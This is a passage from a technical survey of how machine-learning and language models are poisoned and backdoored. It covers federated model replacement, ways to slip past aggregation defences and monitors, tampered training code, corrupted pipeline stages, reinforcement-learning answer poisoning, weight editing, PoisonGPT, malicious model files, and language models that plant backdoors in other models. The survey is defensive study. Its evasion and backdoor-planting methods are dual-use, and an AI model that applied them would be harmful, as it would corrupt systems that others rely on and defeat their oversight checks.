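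Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive statements from its users, is the case people cite most often. It shows the danger of letting strangers shape a live system, but it is weaker evidence about poisoned training data. Some of its offensive posts came from users who told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability in Tay, but that explanation does not establish how much of the behaviour came from training.

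Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and that users could then get around the model's safety rules. Their only source for this claim, known as "Basilisk Venom", is a post that Pliny wrote with a colleague. The claim is plausible, since code repositories are a standard source of training data and anyone can create one, but it is unconfirmed. To confirm it, someone would have to show that the text was in R1's training data and that the trick failed on a comparable model trained without it. They would also have to rule out that R1 found the text through live search, or that the wording works as an ordinary jailbreak on models that have never seen it.

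The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in large quantities and many languages. Some commentators believe it exists mainly to get into training data, and chatbots have repeated its claims. In some of these cases, the chatbot linked to one of the network's articles as a source, so it had probably just retrieved the page through live search. To show an effect through training, researchers would need to turn search off and ask about false claims that appear nowhere else, then compare the answers with those of a model trained before the articles appeared.

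Nightshade, a free tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to artists' pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns to draw the wrong thing. The effect clearly works through training, because the tool's developers trained image generators on altered pictures and observed the results. Like Carlini's, this was a laboratory experiment, and it doesn't show whether the altered pictures that artists have since posted online have damaged any company's product.

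In 2026, activists began encouraging website owners to feed corrupted text to the programs that collect training data. The number of participating sites indicates how much corrupted text is on offer, but not how much of it gets past a developer's filters or what it does to a model. Results from Halder and colleagues suggest that making AI models worse in general would require corrupting a substantial share of all the text a developer collects. A backdoor would take far less corrupted text, but participants would have to agree on one trigger and one behaviour. A campaign that publishes its poison for volunteers to copy also gives developers a sample to filter against.

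## How can the training process itself be poisoned?

An attacker can interfere with training without touching the developer's dataset, which avoids leaving the evidence that a careful reviewer could find if the attacker had planted false examples there. The easiest way to do this is often to join the training as a participant, because some systems train on thousands of computers that the developer doesn't own and can't inspect.

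### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning for data that is too private or too large to collect in one place, such as what people type on their phones. Training goes in rounds:

1. The server picks some participants at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each participant trains the model briefly on their own data.
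3. Each participant sends back the change in the weights, and the data stays on the phone.
4. The server averages the changes and adds the result to the model.

Write $G_t$ for the shared model in round $t$, and $L_i$ for the version that participant $i$ has after training. With $m$ participants in the round, the simplest form of step 4 is

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\,(L_i - G_t)$$

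The server sees only the changes. It can't tell what data produced them, or whether the participant ran the intended training program at all.

### Model replacement

Suppose ten participants share a model with a single weight, currently 2, and one of them is an attacker who wants it to be 5. The other nine have finished learning, so they send back 2 unchanged. If the attacker sends 5, the average is 2.3, and honest updates in later rounds will probably pull it back toward 2. So the attacker sends 32, which makes the average $(9 \times 2 + 32)/10 = 5$.

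Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this *model replacement*. (They also call it model poisoning, in the federated-learning sense of the phrase.) The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ and multiplies its difference from the shared model by the number of participants:

$$\tilde{L} = G_t + m\,(X - G_t)$$

After averaging, the shared model is approximately $X$ only if the honest changes roughly cancel out, which they tend to do once the model has nearly finished learning.

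The researchers tried the attack on two tasks. In the first, 100 participants trained an image classifier, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted it to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or stood in front of a striped wall. In the second, about 83,000 Reddit users each counted as a participant in training a next-word predictor. The attacker wanted it to finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word. These backdoors work on unaltered inputs, so the owner of a green car could activate one unknowingly with an ordinary photo of it.

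One malicious participant in one round was enough to insert a backdoor that worked almost 100% of the time immediately afterwards, without reducing accuracy on the main task. The effect then faded gradually, although even a fairly weak backdoor in the word predictor lasted more than 20 rounds. When the attacker poisoned their own data and sent an ordinary update instead, the attack failed.

Attackers who controlled more participants could maintain the backdoor. In the image task, model replacement with 1% of participants worked as well as data poisoning alone with 20%. In the word task, model replacement needed only eight participants to reach an average success rate of 50%. Data poisoning needed 400 participants according to one passage in the paper, or 2.5% of participants (about 2,000) according to another.

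Timing also affects how long a backdoor lasts. Backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly because the model was still changing a lot. Those planted after 1,000 rounds of a 10,000-round run tended to last, but a phone owner can't choose when the server will pick their phone. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practice than sending backdoored updates over many rounds. With the slower method, a lone attacker's backdoor may fade between rounds.

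### Making the update look ordinary

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied a similar attack with a narrower aim. Ten participants trained a network to sort pictures of clothing, and one of them wanted it to mistake a particular sandal for a sneaker. The attacker trained its copy of the model to give the wrong answer and multiplied the resulting change by ten, a step called *boosting*. After the third round, the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it still learned to sort the other pictures well. Without boosting, adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the attacker's data had no effect.

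Boosting is easy to spot if the server looks for it. The server can apply each update separately and test the resulting model on ordinary pictures. The boosted update never produced a model within 10% of the shared model's accuracy. The server can also measure how far each update is from the others.

To get past both checks, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the following sum small:

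$$\lambda\, L_{\text{target}}(\delta) \;+\; L_{\text{clean}}(\delta) \;+\; \rho\,\lVert \delta - \bar{\delta} \rVert$$

The first term is the loss on the sandal with the wrong label. The second is the loss on ordinary pictures, which keeps the update accurate. The third is the distance from $\bar{\delta}$, the average honest update in the previous round, which keeps the update from standing out. The constants $\lambda$ and $\rho$ set the balance between the terms. Updates made this way passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. When the attacker alternated between a boosted step towards the wrong label and several steps to make the update look normal again, the updates passed both checks in almost every round.

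The two teams criticise each other's attacks, and the experiments give both criticisms some support. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that Bhagoji's boosting makes the model forget the backdoor, so the attacker must take part in every round. The attacker did so in Bhagoji's ten-participant tests, but one phone owner among millions could not expect to. Bhagoji and colleagues reply that model replacement doesn't work until the model has nearly finished learning, and the backdoors that Bagdasaryan's team inserted early in training did fade quickly.

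### Limiting each participant's influence

The simplest defence is *norm clipping*. The norm of an update is its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. If the norm is above a limit $S$, the server shrinks the whole update to fit:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{S}{\lVert \delta \rVert}\right)$$

In the ten-participant example, the attacker tries to change the weight by 30. With a limit of 1, the server shrinks that change to 1, and the average moves only from 2 to 2.1.

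Other defences replace the average. A *trimmed mean* discards the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Here the server would drop the 32 and one of the 2s, leaving an average of 2. A coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each weight, also gives 2.

*Krum* keeps one whole update and discards the others. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ participants are malicious. For each update, it adds up the distances to the $n - f - 2$ closest others, then keeps the update with the lowest total. With ten participants and one attacker, it uses the seven closest. If the attacker sends 32 and the other nine participants send 2, the attacker's total is $7 \times 30 = 210$ and each honest participant's total is zero, so the server keeps a 2.

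All of these defences stop an attacker who sends 32, but an attacker who knows the rule can send something less extreme. Krum can even make the attack easier because the server keeps one update without averaging. The attacker therefore doesn't need to multiply its update and can submit a backdoored model close to the current one. In Bhagoji's test, Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated a round with 1,000 participants and found that Krum had a high chance of choosing an attacker's update even if the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of them, because honest updates were widely scattered and the attacker's were close together.

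The median did better against large updates but could still let a modest one through. Without boosting, Bhagoji's attacker got the model to give the wrong answer with confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. The honest participants in that test all had similar data, which should have made the attacker easier to spot.

Clipping limits what one participant can do in one round, so the attacker needs more rounds or more participants. One person can pose as many participants, which is called a *Sybil* attack. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) notes that spreading the attack over several fake participants makes it stealthier and more accurate. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes attackers who keep the size and variance of their updates within the normal range.

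Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested clipping combined with random noise, a method meant to protect participants' privacy. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. Tighter limits and more noise stopped it but also made the model much worse at predicting words. Backdoors that linked an uncommon sentence to a common word needed smaller updates than others. Five of the ten backdoors tested needed updates too large for the limit used in part of the experiment.

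A defence can be costly even when nobody attacks. People type different things, so an update that looks like an outlier may come from someone who writes in an unusual dialect. Switching from the average to the median lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. (About 20% is the most that such a predictor achieves.)

More recent results on language models are similar. In *FedLNS* (2026), raising the share of malicious participants from zero to 40% increased perplexity by 28% with plain averaging, which has no defence. The increase was smaller with the median (18%), but larger with a trimmed mean (36%) and a limit on norms (48%). The paper's own method, which models the normal pattern of certain weights, kept the increase below 3%. But the model had a perplexity of about 1,250 before any attack, so it had barely learned to predict text, and a better model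 might behave differently.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) uses a small classifier to separate malicious updates from honest ones when participants fine-tune a language model together. It reports good results even with a high proportion of attackers. A participant who knew about the classifier could try to add it to their own loss, as Bagdasaryan's attacker did with other detectors. That method, called *constrain-and-scale*, minimises

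$$\alpha\, L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ covers both the ordinary task and the backdoor, and $L_{\text{anomaly}}$ is whatever the server measures to decide that an update looks suspicious.

### Secure aggregation hides the attacker too

Most of these defences need to examine individual updates. But an update can reveal some of the private data behind it, and many people use federated learning to keep that data private. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

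Suppose one participant wants to send 2 and another wants to send 3. They agree on a secret random number, such as 7. The first adds it and sends 9, and the second subtracts it and sends –4. The server can't recover either original number, but the sum is still 5. Real protocols do this between many pairs of participants and also handle phones that drop out halfway.

If the attacker sends 32 under this protocol, the server receives only the total of 50, not the individual updates. It therefore can't run Krum, find a median, or test each update for accuracy. It could ask every phone to clip its own update, but an attacker would ignore the request. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues described secure and efficient anomaly detection inside the protocol as a difficult open problem. In principle, a participant can attach a cryptographic proof that a hidden update is below a size limit. This would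 block the update of 32, but not a backdoored update within the limit.

### Changing the training code

A company that trains on its own computers avoids malicious participants but still depends on code that its staff didn't write. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) put a backdoor into the code that calculates the loss.

The altered code takes each batch of clean examples, makes copies in memory with a trigger added and the attacker's labels, and calculates a second loss on those copies. It then combines the two:

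$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{main}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

Training on this sum has the same effect as mixing triggered examples into the dataset, but the triggered examples are never stored on disk, so a reviewer could check every stored image and label and find nothing wrong. The attack is *blind* because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. The code therefore has to set the balance $\alpha$ itself, using a method for training on several goals at once, so that the model learns the backdoor without getting worse at its main task.

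Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this method to plant backdoors triggered by a single pixel or a physical object. They also made a model switch to a hidden task that violates people's privacy. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes this method as the type of backdoor attack with the widest range of victims, because one altered library can reach everyone who trains with it.

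Automated tests, which software teams normally use to catch bad code, may not help here. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) explains that many machine-learning projects have no tests of whether the code is correct, and that the malicious loss is designed to leave normal training behaviour unchanged. A test that checks whether the loss goes down would therefore pass. Comparing the code with a trusted copy is more promising. The second loss also needs extra computation at each step, so an unexplained slowdown might be a sign of the attack.

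### Changing the order of the data

Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, so the order of the batches can affect the result. Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 5, and each example pulls it a tenth of the way towards the example's value. The dataset contains fifty 0s and fifty 10s. If the program shuffles them, the weight usually ends within a couple of units of 5. If all the 0s come first, it ends at about 9.95.

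*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), by Shumailov and colleagues, tested attacks that use only the developer's own examples. Reordering the batches lowered test accuracy from 90.5% to 78.7% on one image task and from 75.6% to 53.1% on a harder one, but made almost no difference on a third task, sorting news articles. Moving individual examples between batches did more damage, lowering accuracy to 35% in the worst case for the first image task and to 62% on the news task.

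Checking the data would not reveal this attack, because every example is genuine and correctly labelled. Even a cryptographic hash of the dataset would match. Training accuracy can also be misleading: in the first image task, reordering the batches raised it from 95.5% to 99.4%, while accuracy on held-out images fell. Testing on held-out images would reveal the damage but not its cause.

A backdoor planted through data order would be harder to notice. The attacker could look for batches of clean examples whose combined gradient resembles the gradient from data containing the trigger, much as the gradient-matching attack does with altered images. To check for this, a developer would have to record the order of examples during training and compare it with the order a trusted random number generator would have produced.

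### Changing the network's design or the compiler

The contractor in BadNets had to hide the trigger detector in the weights because the customer had chosen the network's design. An attacker who can change the design can instead add a small path from the input to the output that does nothing unless the trigger is present. If the path has no adjustable weights, training can't change it. The backdoor would remain even if the developer checked the data and retrained the network from scratch, so the place to look for it is the code that defines the network.

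An attacker could also tamper with the *compiler*, the program that often translates a trained model into instructions for a phone or specialised chip. The compiler could add a check for the trigger during translation, so that only the translated version would contain the backdoor, while the data, training code and saved weights would all be clean. Comparing the two versions' answers on ordinary inputs wouldn't reveal it. Because this attack comes after training, it is close to tampering with the model file, but inspecting the original file would reveal nothing wrong. A better check would be to compile the same model with a second, independent compiler and compare the resulting programs, although untampered compilers also produce different code from one another.

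### Training language models on strangers' computers

Companies usually train large language models in data centres they control. A few projects now spread the work over the internet, partly so that people without a data centre can help build them. This brings back the problem of untrusted participants.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and let anyone with enough hardware join the training. Participants trained separately for 30 steps at a time and then shared compressed changes to the weights, much as in federated averaging. The model scored about as well on several standard tests as Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model of similar size.

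In each round, a validator scored some of the updates by measuring whether they lowered the loss on small samples of text. It penalised participants whose updates helped more on random text than on the text assigned to them, a pattern that suggests copying. The system also scaled updates relative to the median norm, so no participant could dominate by sending a very large one. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) had earlier used this scoring scheme to train a model with 1.2 billion weights.

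These checks make it harder to get paid for useless work or to ruin the model with one update. They protect less against backdoors, because an update that plants a backdoor can still improve predictions on ordinary text and score well.

### Corrupting one stage of a pipeline

In Covenant-72B, each participant needed at least eight expensive processors to hold a full copy of the model. Another approach is to split the model into *stages*, each containing a few layers, and give each computer only one stage. During training, each stage receives numbers called *activations* from the stage before it, does its part of the calculation and passes the result on. Gradients travel through the stages in reverse order.

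Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Agora* to train a model with 8.6 billion weights. Over 40 days, 330 computers took part, most with consumer graphics cards, and no participant held more than one of the seven stages. A central gatekeeper checked each computer's software package before letting it join. The check works only if the computer's owner can't fake it or change the software afterwards.

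An attacker who controls only one stage of a model during training can plant a backdoor in it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a model with 1 billion weights into four stages and gave the attacker control of the second. Honest participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance. The attacker couldn't read any of these conversations or see the model's answers.

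Before the shared training, the attacker took the public starting model and trained only its second stage to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attacker used the difference between the trained stage's weights and the original ones as the direction in which to push the weights. During the shared training, the attacker added a tenth of that difference every 25 steps, up to the full amount.

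The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model fine-tuned without the attack. The loss on financial conversations hardly changed, so the other participants would have had little reason for concern. Inspecting the financial data would not have revealed the attack either, because the harmful examples were only ever on the attacker's own computer. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of requests. When the attacker added the whole difference at the beginning instead, safety training removed the backdoor. The attacker needs to know the starting model and which layers they hold. The experiment used one small model with no defences.

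*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), from the same company as Agora, proposes monitoring pipelines with trusted computers placed between the stages. These computers keep a running average of the activations and gradients passing through. The system flags messages that differ too much from that average and bans workers who repeatedly send them.

In the main tests, 128 workers trained a model with 0.6 billion weights, and a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. When attackers sent zeros instead of real activations, the final loss was 11.8 without monitoring. With monitoring it was 3.8, about the same as with no attack. The monitor caught nearly all attacks on activations but missed attackers who reversed the signs of gradients, though those attacks raised the loss only from 3.8 to 3.9–4.0. When three of every eight workers were malicious and used several types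 of attack at once, the monitor caught 92% of the malicious workers on one dataset, but about one in six of the workers it flagged was honest.

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an attacker who stays below the detection threshold can move the model only a limited distance from where it would otherwise have ended up. This result is reassuring about sabotage, where the damage shows in the loss, but much less reassuring about backdoors, because Ersoy's attack barely affected the loss. The system also requires honest computers for monitoring and for the first and last stages, an honest majority at every other stage, and a warm-up period with no attacks.

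### Reinforcement learning with shared answers

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many computers because they can exchange text instead of weights. In a common method called *GRPO*, a model writes several answers to the same question. A simple rule gives each one a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then compares each reward with the average $\mu$ for the group, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

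$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If $A_i$ is positive, training makes every token in that answer more likely. If it is negative, training makes them all less likely.

When one company runs the whole process, attackers have one less opportunity for poisoning because there are no human preference labels to corrupt (*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, 2026). But if outsiders supply the answers, they can submit bad ones that still earn a reward.

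Say the group has twelve answers, and an attacker writes three of them. All three are correct but include an irrelevant phrase. Three of the nine honest answers are also correct. Half the answers earn a reward, so $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, and every correct answer gets $A_i = 1$. The phrase appears in half the answers that training encourages and in none that it discourages, so the model learns to write it.

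Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen tried this in *Hail to the Thief* (2025), using models with 1.5 billion weights and one malicious computer in four. Within about 40 training steps, the honest models were adding the attacker's phrase to almost all their answers. In another test, about 90% of answers used the false claim that two and two make five. A third attack got models to load the attacker's code library in more than half of their programs, and a fourth more than doubled the length of their answers. The attacker didn't need to know the correct answers, because taking the most common answer from several attempts worked as well in the two attacks tested this way.

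The researchers tested two defences. In one, every computer checks whether each token in a shared answer is among the 50 its own copy of the model ranks as most likely. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the code library. It didn't stop the false sum, because "5" is a plausible enough token after an equals sign. It also didn't stop the long answers, which the attacker had selected from the model's own output. The check also requires all the computers to have the same model.

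The other defence uses a separate language model as a judge. It stopped the phrase and the library but not the long answers, and the models eventually unlearned the false sum. In a separate test, the judge accepted only 1.5% of answers with the false sum and 3.8% of those with the phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of good answers. A larger judge accepted 96% of good answers but missed the irrelevant phrase 37% of the time. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test attackers who write their answers to fool the judge.

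*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a real training run in which validators checked answers from outside computers before any were used for training. They used a form of hashing that was much faster than repeating each computer's work. This should catch text that the attacker wrote by hand, but not necessarily someone who generated 80 genuine answers and submitted the longest, which is how Blagoev's attacker made the models long-winded. To prevent that, the project could assign the random seed for each answer and make the computation exactly repeatable, so that a participant has only one valid answer to submit.

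## How can a trained model be altered or replaced?

A finished model is a file of weights, so an attacker can edit some of the weights, replace the whole file, or publish a compromised model and wait for other people to build on it.

### One borrowed model, from download to product

Suppose a small company wants to build a chatbot for a bank's customers. It can't afford to pre-train a language model, so it borrows one. Attackers have an opening at every step:

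1. A developer publishes a checkpoint on a public repository such as Hugging Face. An intruder with the developer's password could replace the file, or the model could already contain a backdoor from its training.
2. Other people publish their own versions of the model, which they have fine-tuned, compressed or converted to another format. Any of them could have altered the weights.
3. The company downloads one of these versions and loads it. Some file formats allow the attacker's code to run on the company's computer at this point.
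4. The company fine-tunes the model on its own data, and may add an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that somebody else trained. A backdoor in the downloaded weights may survive the fine-tuning, and the adapter may contain another.
5. The company compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware. Compression can switch on behaviour that the uncompressed model did not show in tests.
6. The company copies the result to its servers. An intruder or a dishonest employee can swap the file here, after all the testing is over.

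At steps 1 and 6, an outsider has to break into somebody's systems. At step 2, anyone with an account can publish a model, but they have to persuade people to use it.

### Editing weights without training

An attacker can replace the whole model file with one trained on poisoned data. Editing the existing model's weights is quicker and needs far fewer examples. It relies on the idea that some layers of a language model work like a lookup table. Such a layer receives a list of numbers $k$, the *key*, representing a piece of text. It multiplies the key by a matrix of weights $W$ to get another list, the *value*, which later layers use. If the key represents "the first man on the moon", the value leads the model towards "Neil Armstrong".

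To change the value for one particular key $k_*$ by an amount $r$, the attacker adds a single term to the matrix:

$$W' = W + \frac{r\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W'k = Wk + r\,\frac{k_*^{\top}k}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

The last fraction is 1 when $k$ equals $k_*$, so the value changes by the full amount, and 0 when the two keys have nothing in common, so the value stays the same. A key that overlaps with $k_*$ by a tenth gets a tenth of the change, so the attacker has to limit how much $k_*$ overlaps with the keys of ordinary text.

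*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate version of this edit that plants backdoors. The attacker downloads a clean model, edits it, and uploads it as a good general-purpose model. A backdoor is harder to write into the weights than a single fact, because the trigger can appear in any sentence and its key varies with the surrounding words. Li and colleagues therefore inserted the trigger at a random place in each of 15 short examples and calculated a separate key and value for each one. To keep the edit from disturbing other text, they also used the 15 clean originals and an estimate of the keys the model normally handles.

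The tests used two older open models, GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion weights and GPT-J with 6 billion. The edits took about two minutes on GPT2-XL and six on GPT-J, and changed 2% to 3% of the weights. After the edits, GPT2-XL's score on an unrelated question-answering test went from 44.5% to 44.3%. Fine-tuning the same model on 15 poisoned examples, the conventional method, lowered the score to 33.4%.

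The researchers then fine-tuned the backdoored models on the whole clean training set for each task, as a cautious user might. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model and task | Edited weights | Edited weights, after clean fine-tuning | Conventional poisoning | Conventional poisoning, after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 100% | 74% | 22% |
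| GPT2-XL, news topics | 99.95% | 99.9% | 31% | 3% |
| GPT-J, sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 89% | 95% | 0% |
| GPT-J, news topics | 100% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison is unfair to conventional poisoning, which needs more than 15 examples to work. With more than 67,000 examples, half of them poisoned, conventional poisoning also planted backdoors that worked about 99% of the time, although it took hours and did more harm to the models' other abilities. Li and colleagues chose rare words as triggers, partly so that clean fine-tuning data would be unlikely to include them.

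### Poisoned weights that outlast the user's own training

Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed in 2020 that a backdoor in a pre-trained language model can still affect the model's behavior on a task after a user fine-tunes it for that task. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) cites this as an early demonstration of the problem.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a newer example, in which the trigger is the length of the input and the model responds by revealing its system message. The researchers planted the backdoor using coding data, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. Fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate, but the model still revealed its system message in about 40% of triggered cases, when it was supposed to name a news category. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean starting point, so the company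 in the example would see nothing unusual in its score.

### PoisonGPT

Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* (2023) is the best-known demonstration of a poisoned public model. They edited GPT-J to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, leaving its other answers largely unchanged. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original.

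According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention that the model would give false information. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the model's creators publicly described it as malicious. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload files under its real name, so the trick depended on users overlooking the missing letter.

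Huynh and Hardouin argued that benchmarks would not catch such a model, because its accuracy on one of them, ToxiGen, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen is about toxic language, so it would be unlikely to detect a false claim about the moon. The edit had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the moon landing could have noticed it. However, an attacker could choose a more obscure fact, and nobody can ask a model about every fact. Mithril Security, the company behind the demonstration, was developing a product to certify where models come from.

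### Language models that edit other models

In both attacks, people chose which layers to edit and which formula to use. Researchers have since used language models to make these choices.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave an inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a written description of a backdoor, several hundred labelled reviews, and tools for inspecting and changing another model's weights. The backdoor was meant to make the other model label positive reviews as negative when a certain symbol stood alone just before the answer. The targets were three open models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights. DeepSeek produced a working backdoor in all 18 runs, with an average success rate of 99.2%. A run took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 on average.

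The editor's first attempts also set off the behaviour on near-copies of the trigger, raising the error rate there by 25 to 55 percentage points in the worst cases. By testing and revising its edits, the editor reduced the increase to under four points on average. In 17 of the 18 runs it settled on the model's final layer, whereas Li and colleagues had poor results with the last five layers of GPT2-XL. The trigger's position probably explains the difference. Liu's trigger came right before the answer, but Li's could be anywhere in the text, so later layers still had to carry its effect to the end.

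Wang and colleagues made the task harder. The five language models they tested could read and edit the target model's weights but could not run the model or see any examples from its task. All five backdoored a small digit classifier, and GPT-6 Astra did so by changing six of the classifier's roughly 235,000 weights. Four also backdoored a larger image classifier. Only Astra backdoored a language model with half a billion weights, by changing 0.02% of them.

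DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the four that failed on the language model, with a success rate of 3.45%. The targets and triggers differed from those in Liu's experiment, but being able to test each edit and try again seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues did not have complete records of failed attempts, so their results can't be used to estimate how likely a new request is to succeed. Both studies also assume that the attacker can already change the weights. That is easy with a model anyone can download, but the attacker still has to get the altered copy to a victim.

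### Files that run code

Unlike a poisoned model, whose weights cause its bad behavior, a *malicious model file* can attack the computer that loads it, even if the model inside works correctly and no one ever queries it.

This is possible because some checkpoints use *pickle*, a file format from the Python programming language that stores instructions for rebuilding data. Loading the file runs those instructions, and an attacker can add others, for example to download malware or copy passwords. Some models also come with their own code, which users have to run to use the model.

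In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported finding two such models on Hugging Face. Their files opened a connection that would let an outsider control the computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them. The attacker had used an unusual form of compression and damaged each file after the malicious part. The scanner failed on the damaged files, but Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so the attacker's code would run before Python reached the damaged part. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a test of the method than a working attack. Hugging Face removed them within a day.

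Formats such as *safetensors* keep malicious code out of model files by storing only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. They do not protect against a backdoor in the numbers themselves. Such a backdoor is harder to confirm than malicious code, which an analyst can read to see what it does. Known cases may therefore be a poor guide to how common poisoned weights are.

### Adapters

Fine-tuning a large model changes billions of weights, so many people train an adapter instead. In the most common kind, *LoRA*, the original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed and the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, while $B$ and $A$ with an inner dimension of 8 contain only 64,000 in total. People share adapters as small files and load them alongside a model they already have.

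A poisoned adapter leaves the model file untouched, so a company could verify the model and still load a backdoor. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that made three language models add an unrequested line to the programs they wrote, which harmlessly printed a greeting. Across the three models, the line appeared in 31, 32 and 33 of the 33 test programs. These adapters needed no trigger, so a user would soon notice the extra line, and the models passed only about half of the coding tests. The paper cites other work in which adapters kept their normal accuracy and misbehaved only when a trigger appeared.

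### Behaviour that appears only after compression

Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights to a small set of values, which is called *quantisation*. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many different models therefore turn into the same compressed model.

An attacker can exploit this in two stages. They first train a malicious model, with weights $\theta_{\text{bad}}$, and work out the range in which each weight would round to the same value. Then they retrain the model to behave well, without letting any weight leave its range. Writing $Q$ for the rounding:

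$$\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(\theta) = Q(\theta_{\text{bad}})$$

An attacker can publish a model that passes its tests but becomes malicious when users compress it. For example, the attacker might change a weight of 0.27 in the malicious model to 0.34 in the published version, knowing that compression will round both to 0.3. Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this attack on language models in 2024, making them produce insecure code, among other effects. The attacker has to predict which compression method people will use, but a few methods are very popular. A company can partly protect itself by testing the compressed model it plans to release, although these tests would still miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

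### Backdoors in a tool for inspecting models

A *sparse autoencoder* helps researchers see what is happening inside a language model. Its encoder converts the activations at one layer into a long list of features, most of them zero, that people can often interpret. Its decoder converts the features back into activations. Some researchers only read the features, while others steer the model by changing a feature and replacing the original activations with the decoder's output.

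Ahlers and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit steering. They asked each of three language models to write programs containing the extra greeting, and kept the programs that included it. They then trained the decoder until the model wrote similar programs without being asked for the greeting. They left the language model and the encoder unchanged. Each attack used only 25 programming tasks, with the request phrased in ten ways.

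With the altered decoder, the models added the greeting to most of the 139 test programs. Across all the layers where the autoencoder could be inserted, the median success rates for the three models were 92%, 88% and 88%. The greeting never appeared with the original autoencoder. Someone inspecting the features would notice little wrong, because a given activation still produced the same features. A standard measure of how well the autoencoder preserves the model's predictions changed by about half a percentage point or less in two of the models. In the third, it fell from 77% to 60% at one layer, which a careful user could have noticed.

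Adding a trigger made the attack much less reliable. Ahlers and colleagues tried to make the greeting appear when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023. At the best layer of one model, this worked for 98.6% of tasks, with no false alarms. Across all layers, the median was 9% to 14%, depending on the model. An attacker can publish an autoencoder for the layer that works best, but the victim then has to use it at that layer. The experiment used one training run per layer and one harmless line of code. Some of the original autoencoders also made the models much worse at programming, so fewer people would use them for that.

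The researchers recommend comparing the model's behaviour with and without the autoencoder and checking where the file came from, but they tested neither defence.

### What a signature proves

A cryptographic hash, the short code that dataset maintainers use to detect replaced pictures, can detect a replaced model file equally well. But a hash published on the same page as the model offers little protection, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

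A *digital signature* deals with this. The publisher makes it from the file's hash and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. It does not show that the model was clean when they signed it, or that the key's owner is honest. For example, "EleuterAI" could have signed PoisonGPT with its own key and produced a valid signature.

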